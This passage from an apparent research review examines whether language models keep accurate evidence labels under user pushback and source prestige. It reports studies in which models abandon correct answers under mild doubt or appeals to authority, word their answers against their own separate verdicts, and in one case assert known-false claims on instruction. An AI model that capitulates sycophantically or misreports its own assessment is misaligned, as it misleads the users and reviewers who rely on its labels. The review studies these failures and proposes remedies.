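The peer-review audits support a less favourable view. There the model had the full paper, which should make its author mostly irrelevant. Howell and colleagues argue that prestige carried no information about the manuscripts because they were identical. That goes slightly too far, since the model couldn't know that the affiliation was invented, and a real affiliation can be evidence of what a paper leaves out. But such evidence justifies only a small adjustment, and it is hard to see how one vague sentence about a "lesser-known institution"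 could justify taking 0.72 points off a paper's score.

An experiment can distinguish between the two views by varying how decisive the evidence is. If models use sources sensibly, an author's name should matter a lot for a bare claim and hardly at all once the evidence settles the question. Misplaced deference would persist even then. Satla and Nagaraj propose an experiment of this kind, and some of their results are already relevant. In one comparison, all 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer, whether the prompt credited it to the model itself or to another model. The evidence there was strong enough to override any preference for a source.

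The results were different in their navigation task, where models had to reach a target on a map that showed every connection and reward. Adding a misleading route to the prompt lowered Command A's success rate by 18.75 percentage points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 13.54. Without that route, the two models had reached the target in only 71% and 80% of attempts, so they couldn't always use the evidence in front of them. A model may likewise defer when it has a paper's full data but can't analyse them well.

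Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether models use a source's track record or only detect it. The models chose between two contradictory sources, one of which had been right more often. The researchers then swapped the track records and measured how many percentage points the model's choices moved towards the source that now had the better one. In a separate condition, a trusted record settled the question.

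| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping records | Accuracy once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 96.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 98.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 100.0% |

All six models could identify the better source, but Qwen3.8-27B made no use of this information and GPT-6 Sol always followed the better source. Once the evidence settled the question, nearly all the models were right nearly all the time, so their differences should matter most for contested and speculative claims, which remain unsettled. For those claims, ignoring a source's record can be as much a mistake as deferring to its name. GPT-5.4 made little use of the records but responded strongly to whether reports rested on independent evidence (70.2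 points), and independent evidence is also a good reason to trust a report.

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, varied the source and the evidence together. They challenged four models on 12 health claims, crediting the challenges to sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization and citing evidence ranging from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. The models hardly shifted on clearly false claims, but shifted more on claims that were exaggerated or too absolute. When the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source produced a larger shift, as we would expect if the models used sources sensibly.

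However, their main score divides each shift by the authority level multiplied by the evidence level, both numbered 1 to 4. A two-point shift therefore scores 0.5 whether a top authority cites the weakest study or an anonymous user cites the strongest. To tell deference from good judgement, readers need the raw shift for each combination of authority and evidence.

To test the status labels, a researcher could first give the model the claim in a single sentence, then add the study's data, then the other studies on the question, and vary the credited author at each stage. An author's good track record should affect the label less as the evidence accumulates, and the author's nationality should not affect it at any stage.

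## When a user pushes back

The climate experiment by Koneru and colleagues is the closest existing test of status labels under pushback. They had a language model split the main findings of the US National Climate Assessments into 770 individual claims, and a specialist on the team checked each claim and its expert confidence level against the original.

The 19 open models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, graded each claim under 16 conditions, which combined four amounts of background with four kinds of user. With the least background, the model saw only the claim. The other three levels added, one after another, a description of the evidence, a list of uncertainties and research gaps, and the experts' explanation of their confidence level. The user was either neutral or argued for a wrong level in one of three ways:

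- stating a belief ("this is Low confidence at best")
- questioning the rating ("Are you sure you're not overestimating?")
- appealing to authority ("Multiple researchers have told me...")

### How far the climate labels moved

When the models were given only the claim, an appeal to authority cut Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52.9% to 4.3% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 50.5% to 7.4%. Mistral-7B's drop means it changed at least 374 of its 770 labels. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell only from 31.8% to 28.3% after the same appeal, but it fell to 14.7% when the user questioned the rating.

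Background material helped some models resist and made others easier to move. These are the percentages of correct labels under the appeal to authority:

| Model | Claim only | Evidence added | Research gaps added | Experts' explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 49.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9 | 16.6 | 11.7 | 47.3 |

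The recovery in the last column is only partly reassuring, because the experts' explanation states their confidence level in standard terms and a model could do well by copying it. Even with the level stated, Mistral-7B got 41% of the labels wrong, and Qwen2.5-32B, one of the largest models in the study, got 33.5% wrong.

Koneru and colleagues emphasise that mentioning research gaps without the experts' explanation can make a model more likely to give way. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B fit this pattern, but both had already become less accurate when they were given the description of the evidence, and Gemma's accuracy fell more at that step (10.3 points) than when the gaps were added (4.9 points). Adding the gaps lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by only 2.3 points and raised Qwen2.5-7B's by 2.6, so the effect is real in some models but not general.

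A plausible reason is that a list of gaps gives some support to a user who says the evidence is thin. The experts had already allowed for those gaps when they chose a level, but a model without their explanation has to weigh them itself. A model writing a literature review is usually in that position, since it has the studies and their stated limitations but no expert's grade to copy.

### Checking the study

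Neither Mistral-7B nor Qwen2.5-7B did better than answering "high" every time, even before the user applied any pressure. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model, scored 54.2% both with a neutral user and under the appeal to authority. That score is 417 correct labels, two more than it would have got by always answering "high". It may have chosen "high" for nearly every claim, whatever the user wrote. If so, its labels were very stable but useless to a reader.

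This check casts doubt on the models' judgement, but the evidence of instability stands because a model that always answered "high" would not have dropped to 4.3%. Steady accuracy, however, is weak evidence of steady labels. Llama-3.1-8B lost little accuracy under the appeal to authority, but it could still have changed hundreds of labels from one wrong level to another, or had gains and losses that cancelled out.

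The paper is also inconsistent about what the user argued for. According to its description of the method, the user argued for "low" when the experts' level was "high" or "very high", and for "very high" when it was "medium" or "low". But in all three pressure prompts printed in the appendix, the user argues for "low".

The results suggest that the objections varied from claim to claim. If the user had always argued for "low", the user would have been right about the 13 claims with that label, and a model that always adopted the user's label would have scored 1.7%. Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-0.5B all scored 0.0% under the appeal to authority when given only the claim, which is the score such a model would get if the user were always wrong. With a fixed "low", a model could score zero only by rejecting the user's suggestion on all 13 claims where it was correct and getting every other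 claim wrong too. The printed prompts are therefore probably the ones for the 587 claims that the experts had graded "high" or "very high".

On that reading, the user argued for a weaker label on 76% of the claims and for a firmer one on 24%. The accuracy figures combine the two, so they don't show whether the models were easier to push towards weaker labels or firmer ones. The difference matters because nobody will check a "medium" claim that has become "very high". If the printed prompts were the only ones, the study contains no evidence about pressure towards firmer labels. The ranked probability score worsened under the most damaging kinds of pressure, meaning the models' answers moved further from the experts' levels, but that is to be expected if users always argued for the far end of the scale.

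Two features of the prompts probably made the falls larger. Each printed objection ends "Please rate it accordingly", so a model that answered "low" may have been following an instruction without reassessing the evidence. The pressure also came in a single turn, before the model had given any label, so "That rating seems too high" referred to a rating that didn't exist. The experiment shows that small models will often give the label a user asks for, but it doesn't measure how often a model withdraws a label it has already given. The evidence on that comes from tests with ordinary questions.

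### Objections that name an answer

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured how much the form of an objection matters. They gave a range of models multiple-choice questions and kept the questions on which the models disagreed. They then challenged each of eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, with another model's answer. The challenged model was right in about half the cases, and the challenge was right in the rest.

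When the user said "The answer should be C", the model changed 75.7% of its right answers and 92.9% of its wrong ones. The figures were 16.4% and 31.7% when the user instead asked it to assess the answer "C" alongside its own earlier analysis. Neither message gave a reason for C. "Please rate it accordingly" is much closer to the first message, which reads like a correction to accept, than to the second, which reads like a question to consider.

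Kim and Khashabi also compared two ways of presenting a full argument. In one, the user replied to the model's answer with the other model's reasoning. In the other, the model saw both answers and their reasoning side by side and chose between them. On average, models gave up 45.2% of their right answers after the user's reply, compared with about 31% when they saw both answers side by side. The gap was much wider for Llama 3.3 70B, at 80.3% and 43.4%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, giving up more right answers in the side-by-side comparison (35.7%) than after the user's reply (26.8%).

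Since the reasoning was the same in both cases, its quality can't explain the difference. A user's endorsement adds a little evidence for an argument, but hardly enough to justify giving up right answers about one and a half times as often. Models also distinguished better between good and bad challenges in the side-by-side format. The share of wrong answers they corrected exceeded the share of right answers they abandoned by 24.6 points, compared with 21.1 for the full argument as a follow-up and 17.1 for "The answer should be C". All three figures overstate how much objections help, because real users are not always right when the model is wrong.

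A similar comparison would work for status labels. The researcher could give the model the case for "contested" and the case for "established" in two ways, once with a user raising one of them as an objection to the model's label, and once side by side without indicating which label the model had chosen.

An objection that names no answer has a different effect. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) used open models and short factual questions to separate the two parts of a typical objection: the statement that the model is wrong and the answer the user prefers. A bare "I think that's wrong" unsettled right answers but corrected few wrong ones. Tran then took 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Repeating the question further corrected two of them and starting a new chat corrected none, but stating the correct answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the wording.

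A bare objection, such as "I don't think that's right", gives a model more information when it is about a status label than when it is about a fact like a country's capital. Ruling out the city the model named leaves hundreds of others, but ruling out "established" leaves only "contested" and "speculative". Both are weaker, so even a bare objection pushes the model towards a weaker label.

### "Are you sure?"

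The best-known early test of objections that give no reason is the FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023). It covered 67,640 conversations with ten models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, on seven classification tasks. After a challenge, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 points. They changed 27.3% of answers after "Are you sure?" and 57.3% after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

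In a task where models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source, 94.5% of GPT-4's changed answers went from "inconsistent" to "consistent", while 74.8% of GPT-3.5's went the other way. These figures depend partly on how many answers started on each side, but they are a reason to count changes toward firmer and weaker labels separately, even when the user doesn't suggest either label.

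These models are now obsolete, and more recent ones differ enormously. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" or, in a separate conversation, "You are wrong!" The table shows how many answers were right, with the right answers lost and wrong answers corrected in brackets:

| Model | At first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
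|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (−2, +7) | 166 (−14, +11) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (−72, +6) | 114 (−30, +11) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (−9, +10) | 49 (−93, +11) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (−6, +12) | 77 (−14, +18) |

GPT-5.2 dropped more than half of its correct answers after a mild question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 71% of its correct answers after a flat contradiction. Each model kept far more of its correct answers under the other challenge, so testing with only one of the two prompts would have made one model look more stable than it was.

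Saadat and Nemzer did not include a plain re-ask, so nobody can tell how many answers would have changed without an objection. Gemini 3 Pro's net gain of five is small enough to come from such changes. GPT-5.2's losses are too large for that to be likely, but oddly, they were more than twice as large after the weaker objection. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that GPT-5.2 treats doubt as a signal that it was wrong. Some replies to "Are you sure?" may instead have hedged without restating an answer. The graders marked each second answer only as right or wrong, with no category for a withdrawn one.

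The benchmark also scored stated confidence, by adding a model's confidence (from 1 to 100) when it was right, subtracting it when it was wrong, and averaging over the 200 questions. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 69.0. As with the climate labels, a constant answer can match the best result, since a model with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones would also score 69.0 if it always gave its confidence as 100. The score therefore doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro was less confident when it was wrong, though Saadat and Nemzer take it as a sign of good calibration. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the score that constant confidence would have given them, by about 10 and 8 points, but they also gave way to pushback the most.

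### Room to reply

How much a model can write before giving its final answer also affects the result. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had four small open models answer multiple-choice questions, objected with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and limited the length of the reply. Lee then read the final answer from the model's probabilities for the four answer letters. With at most 96 tokens, or a few sentences, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. The objection lowered accuracy by 1.3 points with short replies, which was within the margin of error, and raised it by 5.7 points with long ones.

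Whether an objection helps overall depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. Let *a* be the share of answers that were right at first, *k* the share of right answers abandoned and *c* the share of wrong answers corrected:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

This is positive only if *a* is less than the break-even point, *c* / (*c* + *k*). With long replies, Qwen3-4B started at 66.0% and its break-even point was 76%, so its accuracy rose. At the same rates, a model that was right 90% of the time would lose about 8 points. For GPT-5.2 after "Are you sure?", the break-even point was 14%, far below its initial score of 66.5%. The formula also works for status labels if *c* counts only wrong labels that become right, not those that change to another wrong label.

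Koneru and colleagues told their models to answer with only a letter, which left no room to reconsider and could have prevented both corrections and some capitulation. In Lee's tests, OLMo-2 7B gave up 19.7% of its right answers when it could reply at length, but never changed its answer when it had to answer immediately. The models in the climate study changed their answers a great deal without writing any reasoning, probably because the user had supplied the label. Lee's results are a further reason to use free-form replies in tests of status labels.

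### Newer models

Developers report some results on pushback in system cards, which describe a model's tests before release. Anthropic's expert testers found Claude Opus 4.7 prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", according to the press report *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). But its sycophancy scores were similar to those of earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models and better than those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. The card also reports that the model rejected false premises 77.2% of the time, but a false premise is normally part of the question, so the model has not yet given an answer for the user to challenge.

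Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The pressure came from system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before any user writes to it. Mythos 5.1 more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew were false, if it judged them fairly harmless. This matters for a company's own review tool, which the company could instruct to call its findings "established", but it doesn't show how the model responds when a reader objects. None of these results measures the share of correct status labels that a model keeps after an objection.

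Huang and Zhang provide better evidence on newer models, though their questions were moral ones without an agreed answer. When the user was "fairly confident" of the opposite verdict, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 25.5 points more often than drift alone would explain, compared with 2.9 points for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user wrote only "I don't think your answer is right", the increase was 4.0 points for Sonnet 5 and 15.2 for Sonnet 4.6. If the models treat labels as they treat moral verdicts, replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 would make labels less stable when users say what they think the label should be, but more stable when users merely disagree.

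Sonnet 5 could also change an answer it had seemed certain of. In all 21 attempts, it said it was acceptable for someone to pour water on an open wound to clean it, but it switched to "wrong" when the user was fairly confident that the action was wrong. More confident users were not always more persuasive. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 35.6 points when the user leaned hesitantly towards the opposite verdict, but by only 10.8 when the user was certain of it.

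Pushback had little effect on two of the newest models in the study. An opposing opinion shifted Claude Opus 5 by at most 0.2 points, however confident the user was. GPT-6 Astra changed its usual answer in 2 of 24,000 replies, both times after "Are you sure?" It changed its answer more often when Huang and Zhang had it defend one it had given in only a minority of its attempts, doing so in 8 of 44 free-form replies to "Are you sure?" Opus 5's result should be read with caution, because in the earlier experiment by Shapira and colleagues it also rejected most corrections from reliable sources.

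## Whether the judgement changes or only the words

Suppose a model labels a claim "contested", a user objects, and the model replies that the claim is established after all. The reply could be word for word the same whether the model now judges the evidence to be stronger or has changed only what it tells this user.

Shapira and colleagues note that researchers can't establish what a model "thinks" beyond what it says. "Assessment" here means only what other ways of asking show, such as a one-word verdict or the probability the model gives to each label. When a model's report changes from "contested" to "established", its assessment has changed too if these other measures also favour "established", but only the report has changed if they still favour "contested".

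If a model's judgement stayed the same and only its stated label changed, a developer can get the right label by asking for it separately, then put it into the reply. If the judgement changed too, the model will give the same wrong label when asked separately, and it needs better evidence or better training.

A separate verdict is also an answer to a prompt, and it can be unstable too. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), AI judges compared pairs of research ideas for novelty. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs.

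### Asking the same thing another way

What a model says about a claim can change even when no user objects. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they appeared alone but only 10% inside the task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99% and 68%. The tasks included an instruction that discouraged unsolicited comments, so the models left some claims uncorrected because they were following it. Similarly, a model polishing a paragraph may leave the word "established" next to a claim that it would call speculative if someone asked.

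A model that yields to a user may change only its words and not its judgement. According to *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), two models that had accepted a false assumption in their first reply still chose the true statement more than 95% of the time when a separate conversation offered it alongside the false one.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, pressed small models until they adopted a false answer, then asked the question again. In the same conversation, Qwen 3.5 4B returned to the right answer in 93% of cases and Llama 3.2 3B in only 8%. In a fresh conversation, Llama was right in 89%. The question was also worded differently in the two conversations, but in a stricter test with identical final questions, Llama was still right in only 16 of 46 cases with the full history, compared with 42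 of 46 with a neutral one. If a model like Llama gives up a correct label, it will probably keep using the wrong one for the rest of the conversation.

A fresh conversation removes both the objection and the pressure, so it shows what the model would say if nobody had objected. To find out whether an objection changed the model's assessment, a researcher has to keep the objection in the prompt and change how the model answers. Shapira and colleagues' private-grader experiment did this by changing who would see the answer, and its result suggests that politeness alone doesn't explain why the model's answer changes after an objection.

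### Open questions that sound studied

In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested whether models can tell if anyone has already studied a research question, a judgement close to a status label. Zyskind took 40 questions from highly rated papers at COLM 2026, a conference on language models. The papers appeared after the models' training, and the models' searches excluded them, so the right answer was always that the question was still open.

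Each system answered twice, in separate sessions. In the ordinary version, a researcher about to start a project asked whether the question had already been studied. In the other, the system had to answer YES or NO and give a probability, using the papers it had found for its ordinary answer. Two AI models then sorted the ordinary answers into "studied", "open" and "hedged". An answer counted as "open" only if it called the question open and its description of earlier work was consistent with that. An answer that called the question open but implied that related papers had done most of the research counted as "hedged".

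The reporting gap is the share of NO verdicts minus the share of "open" answers:

| System | Verdict: unstudied | Ordinary answer: plainly open | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

One question was whether a model could use a few of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share. Sol's ordinary answer began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." Its verdict was NO, with a 30% probability of earlier study.

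A system that always answered NO would score 100% on these 40 questions, but the six systems' verdicts were also 89–99% accurate on a mixture of studied and open questions, with both kinds weighted equally.

Doubt behind a NO verdict could explain some of the hedging, but not all of it. When Zyskind gave all the systems the same papers, Astra's estimate of the chance of earlier study averaged 25%, and hedging might be reasonable with that much doubt. But in 127 of 210 cases where the verdict put the chance at 10% or less, the ordinary answer still suggested that earlier work had answered some or all of the question.

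The answers also exaggerated what individual papers had done. On the 40 conference questions, the systems 43 times described a paper as answering all, or all but one, of the core parts of the question. An independent check by Astra found 34 of those descriptions wrong. When the systems then checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. Astra was one of the systems under test, but leaving out its answers makes little difference (25 of 28 rejected).

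The systems err mostly in one direction. When someone had already studied a question and the systems had the paper that answered it, they said so plainly in 88–100% of ordinary answers. A model that treats status labels the same way would report "established" reliably but make speculative claims sound better supported than its own verdict implies, which is more harmful than making established claims sound speculative.

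### What drives the hedging

Closely related work seems to cause much of the hedging. Zyskind made more open questions by changing one or two core parts of a question that a published paper had answered. Each came with that paper and three others on the same topic. Replacing the closest paper with another on the topic reduced hedging from 61% to 33% across the six systems, and from 70% to 18% for Astra. The verdicts changed much less, from NO in 97% of cases with the closest paper to NO in 91% without it.

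The average combines different results for different developers. Hedging fell by about 50 points in each OpenAI system, but among the Anthropic systems it fell by only 12 in Sonnet and 5 in Fable, and rose by 2 in Opus. This may be partly because the Anthropic systems could recall most of the missing papers. Across all six systems, replacing the paper reduced hedging by 47 points when the system didn't recall it and by 14 when it did.

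More capable models had larger reporting gaps. Zyskind gave 22 models the same questions and papers and compared them using a public index of capability. Capability correlated at 0.65 with the accuracy of the verdicts and at 0.81 with the reporting gap. Some of the second correlation is arithmetic, because a model that wrongly judges open questions to be studied gives fewer NO verdicts and so has a smaller gap. But the share of plainly "open" answers on the conference questions also fell as capability rose (correlation −0.75).

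The assessment can also depend on how the question is asked. Zyskind tried five phrasings on two systems, and "Is this research question novel?" produced the widest gaps, 98 points for Astra and 82 for Sonnet. A novelty grade from 1 to 5 was also a poor substitute for the verdict. When the answering paper was withheld, the systems' estimates of the probability that a question had already been studied separated studied from open questions fairly well (an AUROC of 0.84), but their novelty grades hardly separated them at all (0.52).

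### Building the reply from the verdict

Zyskind's correction uses a fixed template to write the answer from the separate verdict. The verdict comes first, followed by what the closest paper leaves unanswered, based on the model's own check of that paper, and then the remaining papers as related work. This raised Astra's share of plainly "open" answers from 8% to 95%. When all six systems had the same papers, the overall share rose from 52% to 92%.

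Asking a model to begin with its verdict raised the share much less, from 52% to 63%. The opening usually matched the separate verdict, but the account of earlier work that came after it still made the question sound partly answered.

Part of the template's success is automatic, because it prints the verdict and the verdict was usually right. In a harder test of 60 questions, half of them studied, the share of answers that plainly stated the true status rose with the template from 47% to 88% for Astra and from 68% to 95% for Sonnet. The template can't correct a wrong verdict. With the shared papers, Fable judged 82% of the conference questions to be open, and its rebuilt answers described the same 82% as open.

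It is uncertain whether the correction would change what researchers do. Zyskind had AI models read the answers and advise on the project. One pair of these models recommended explaining what was new about as often after the correction as before (49% and 52%), while another pair made that recommendation much less often (39%, down from 70%). No human readers took part, AI models also sorted the answers, and most questions were about machine learning.

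The same approach should work for status labels, and it costs little to run. A review tool could request each label in a separate call with the same sources and print it beside the claim. The tool would also have to check the surrounding prose, because a sentence that presents one small study as near-proof can mislead readers even when the claim is correctly labelled "speculative".

### Four measures of confidence that disagree

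If a single verdict can mislead, it is natural to look for a second measure of the assessment. Tran recorded stated confidence and three others on the same conversations:

- **Likelihood:** how probable the model finds the words of its own answer, averaged over the answer.
- **Probe:** a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. Tran fitted it to the first answers and then left it unchanged.
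- **P(True):** the probability the model gives to "true" when the prompt asks whether its answer is true or false.

Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions and got 59.5% right. The table shows its accuracy after each kind of user message and the average change in each measure, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

| User's message | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
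|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user supplied the right answer, accuracy rose by 25 points and stated confidence fell. When the user only asked again, accuracy hardly changed, but likelihood and the probe's reading both rose. A researcher who relied on stated confidence would conclude that the model had become less sure, and one who relied on likelihood would conclude the opposite.

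What the user did also had less influence than the answer the user supplied. The model lost 77 right answers when the user stated a wrong answer without calling the model mistaken, 30 when the user objected and included the wrong answer, and 71 when the user objected without giving an answer.

P(True) gives the clearest sign that the model's stated answer can change without its judgement changing. On the 30 right answers that became wrong after an objection with a wrong answer, P(True) fell by 0.845 on average, and since it can't have started above 1, it ended at 0.155 or lower on average. The model had adopted the user's answer but rated it as probably false when a separate prompt asked about it. P(True) also still separated right answers from wrong ones well after these objections, with an AUROC of 0.86, while the AUROCs of likelihood and the probe fell from about 0.85 to 0.63 and 0.65.

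The probe seems to follow the answer the model keeps, whether or not that answer is right. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B kept getting wrong, the probe's estimate that the answer was right rose by 0.38. It still rose by 0.32 when Tran tested the probe only on questions it had not been fitted to. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise, but the pattern did not hold on unseen questions in four other models. Tran makes no claim about what the models believe, and most of the study was exploratory. Of the two hypotheses Tran registered before the main experiment, one failed and the other was inconclusive.

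Stated confidence has a similar weakness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and state their confidence, then decide whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence generally predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. So if a model's confidence in a label falls after an objection, the model may be more willing to withdraw the label without the label being any more likely to be wrong.

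### Models that face a sceptic

A label that stays the same raises the same problem. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) studied how three open models answered questions about climate science, vaccine safety and evolution when the user was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The question stayed the same across these users. Cheon collected 135,000 single replies and counted phrases that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged, or presented both sides as equally credible.

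None of the models retreated from the consensus on climate change in these single replies. Llama-3.1-8B asserted it more strongly when the user was strongly sceptical, and its rate of consensus phrases rose from 0.066 to 0.185. An AI judge that compared pairs of Llama's replies found the one to the sceptic more assertive 63.6% of the time (chance would be 50%). Qwen2.5-7B asserted the consensus slightly more often (+0.054) but in a softer tone, and Mistral-7B hardly changed (+0.002). Users who were merely concerned had almost no effect on any of the models.

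Llama, Qwen and Mistral might all keep the label "established" in such a test, but apparently for different reasons. Cheon trained a probe to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The probe was right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral looked robust because it largely failed to represent the scepticism.

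That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the evidence. An accuracy of 72% is above chance, so Mistral's activity carried some information about the user. The sceptical prompts also contained extra words, so a probe with a perfect score might be detecting those words rather than a doubtful user.

Probes can miss things too. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) gave models questions with an unstated middle step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Scripted peers then agreed on a wrong answer. Three of the four models still showed clear traces of the original middle step ("Spain") when they gave in and stated the peers' answer. But when a coordinator ordered the models to give a wrong answer, the traces became weak or vanished. Ni and Zou therefore treat a trace as informative, though not as proof of belief, and they don't treat a missing trace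 as evidence that the model dropped the idea. Probes can also give false positives. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) first seemed to find an internal signal of yielding, but it largely disappeared on new questions.

Cheon's causal test doesn't settle whether the judgement changes or only the words. Cheon copied Llama's internal state from a neutral conversation into a sceptical one, at the layer where the probe had worked. This restored the neutral behaviour in half of the cases, and in 83% of the cases where the two conversations had produced different replies. But the effect wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.39), and Cheon did not establish a clean positive control to show that the method could detect a real effect.

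The models also became less steady over longer conversations. After five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, Llama's average assertiveness had barely changed (2.63 to 2.54), but its statements of fact had become weaker by 0.38 and its rebuttals of myths stronger by 0.50. Qwen's assertiveness fell by 0.22. Mistral's, which had not shifted in single replies to the sceptic, rose by 0.17. These figures come from a modest number of questions, so the direction of each change is more reliable than its size.

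Steadiness on one subject didn't carry over to another either. When the user was sceptical, Llama used more consensus phrases to rebut climate myths (+0.133) but fewer to rebut vaccine myths (−0.050). Qwen's statements of fact changed by almost the same amount on both subjects. The vaccine result is a small change in wording and doesn't show that Llama came to accept the myths, but a test on climate claims alone would have missed it.

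A low flip rate for status labels can therefore come from a model that considered an objection and found it worthless, or from one that barely processed it. A researcher without access to the model's internals can check by asking the model, in a separate call with the same conversation, what the user thinks of the label. If the model can't answer correctly, its unchanged label isn't evidence that it can resist pressure. A correct answer wouldn't prove that the model had considered the objection, so the test also needs objections backed by good evidence.

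## What a label that changes can still tell a reader

A label that might have changed under pressure is less informative than it looks, but it is rarely useless. How useful it is depends on whether the model changes its label more often when the first one was wrong, and on whether the reader can still see the first one.

### A worked example in odds and bits

Suppose 50 of 100 claims are established and 50 are speculative, and a model labels 45 of the first group and 10 of the second "established". That label goes to 90% of the established claims and 20% of the speculative ones, so it multiplies the odds that a claim is established by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. This raises the probability from 50% to 82%. The label "speculative" goes to 80% of the speculative claims and 10% of the established ones, so it multiplies the odds that a claim is speculative by 8.

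The value of both labels together can be expressed in bits. If a claim has probability p of being established, the uncertainty about it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Uncertainty is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. After the label "established", 0.68 bits remain, and after "speculative", 0.50. The model uses the first label 55 times and the second 45 times, so the average is 0.60 bits, which means the labels have removed 0.40 of the original 1 bit.

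Now users object to every "established" label. The table shows what happens if the model gives way in different ways:

| Model's response | "Established" labels left (right, wrong) | "Established" multiplies odds by | "Speculative" divides odds by | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives way | 45, 10 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 0.40 bits |
| Gives way 60% of the time, right or wrong | 18, 4 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.09 bits |
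| Always gives way | 0, 0 | (unused) | 1.0 | 0 bits |
| Gives up 5 right labels and 8 wrong ones | 40, 2 | 20 | 4.8 | 0.50 bits |

In the second row, an "established" label that remains is as reliable as before, because the model dropped the same proportion of correct and incorrect "established" labels. The "speculative" label is less reliable, because it now covers 32 established claims as well as 46 speculative ones.

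A reader who can see the first labels loses nothing in that case. Of the 33 claims whose labels changed, 27 are established and 6 are speculative, so the odds that such a claim is established are still 4.5 to 1. The reader should ignore the change and use the first label. A review tool that overwrites its labels after a conversation loses more than three-quarters of their information, which it could avoid by keeping a record of the first labels.

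In the third row, the model adopts the user's label. That label can still be accurate if the user is a specialist, but the reader learns nothing from it about the claim beyond what the user already knew. If someone argues a model into saying "speculative" and then cites it, the model's label is not an independent second opinion.

The last row shows that the labels can improve when the model gives way to pushback. It keeps most of its right labels and drops most of its wrong ones, so the "established" label becomes much more reliable.

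### Reliability limits validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem with tests that give the same person different scores on different days. In classical test theory, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E. Here "true" means only the average over many repetitions, so a true score can be wrong. Reliability is the share of the variation in X that comes from T, and the correlation between two repetitions estimates it. Validity is the correlation between X and an outside standard Y, such as experts' labels. Random error is unrelated to Y, so X can correlate with Y only through T:

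corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √reliability

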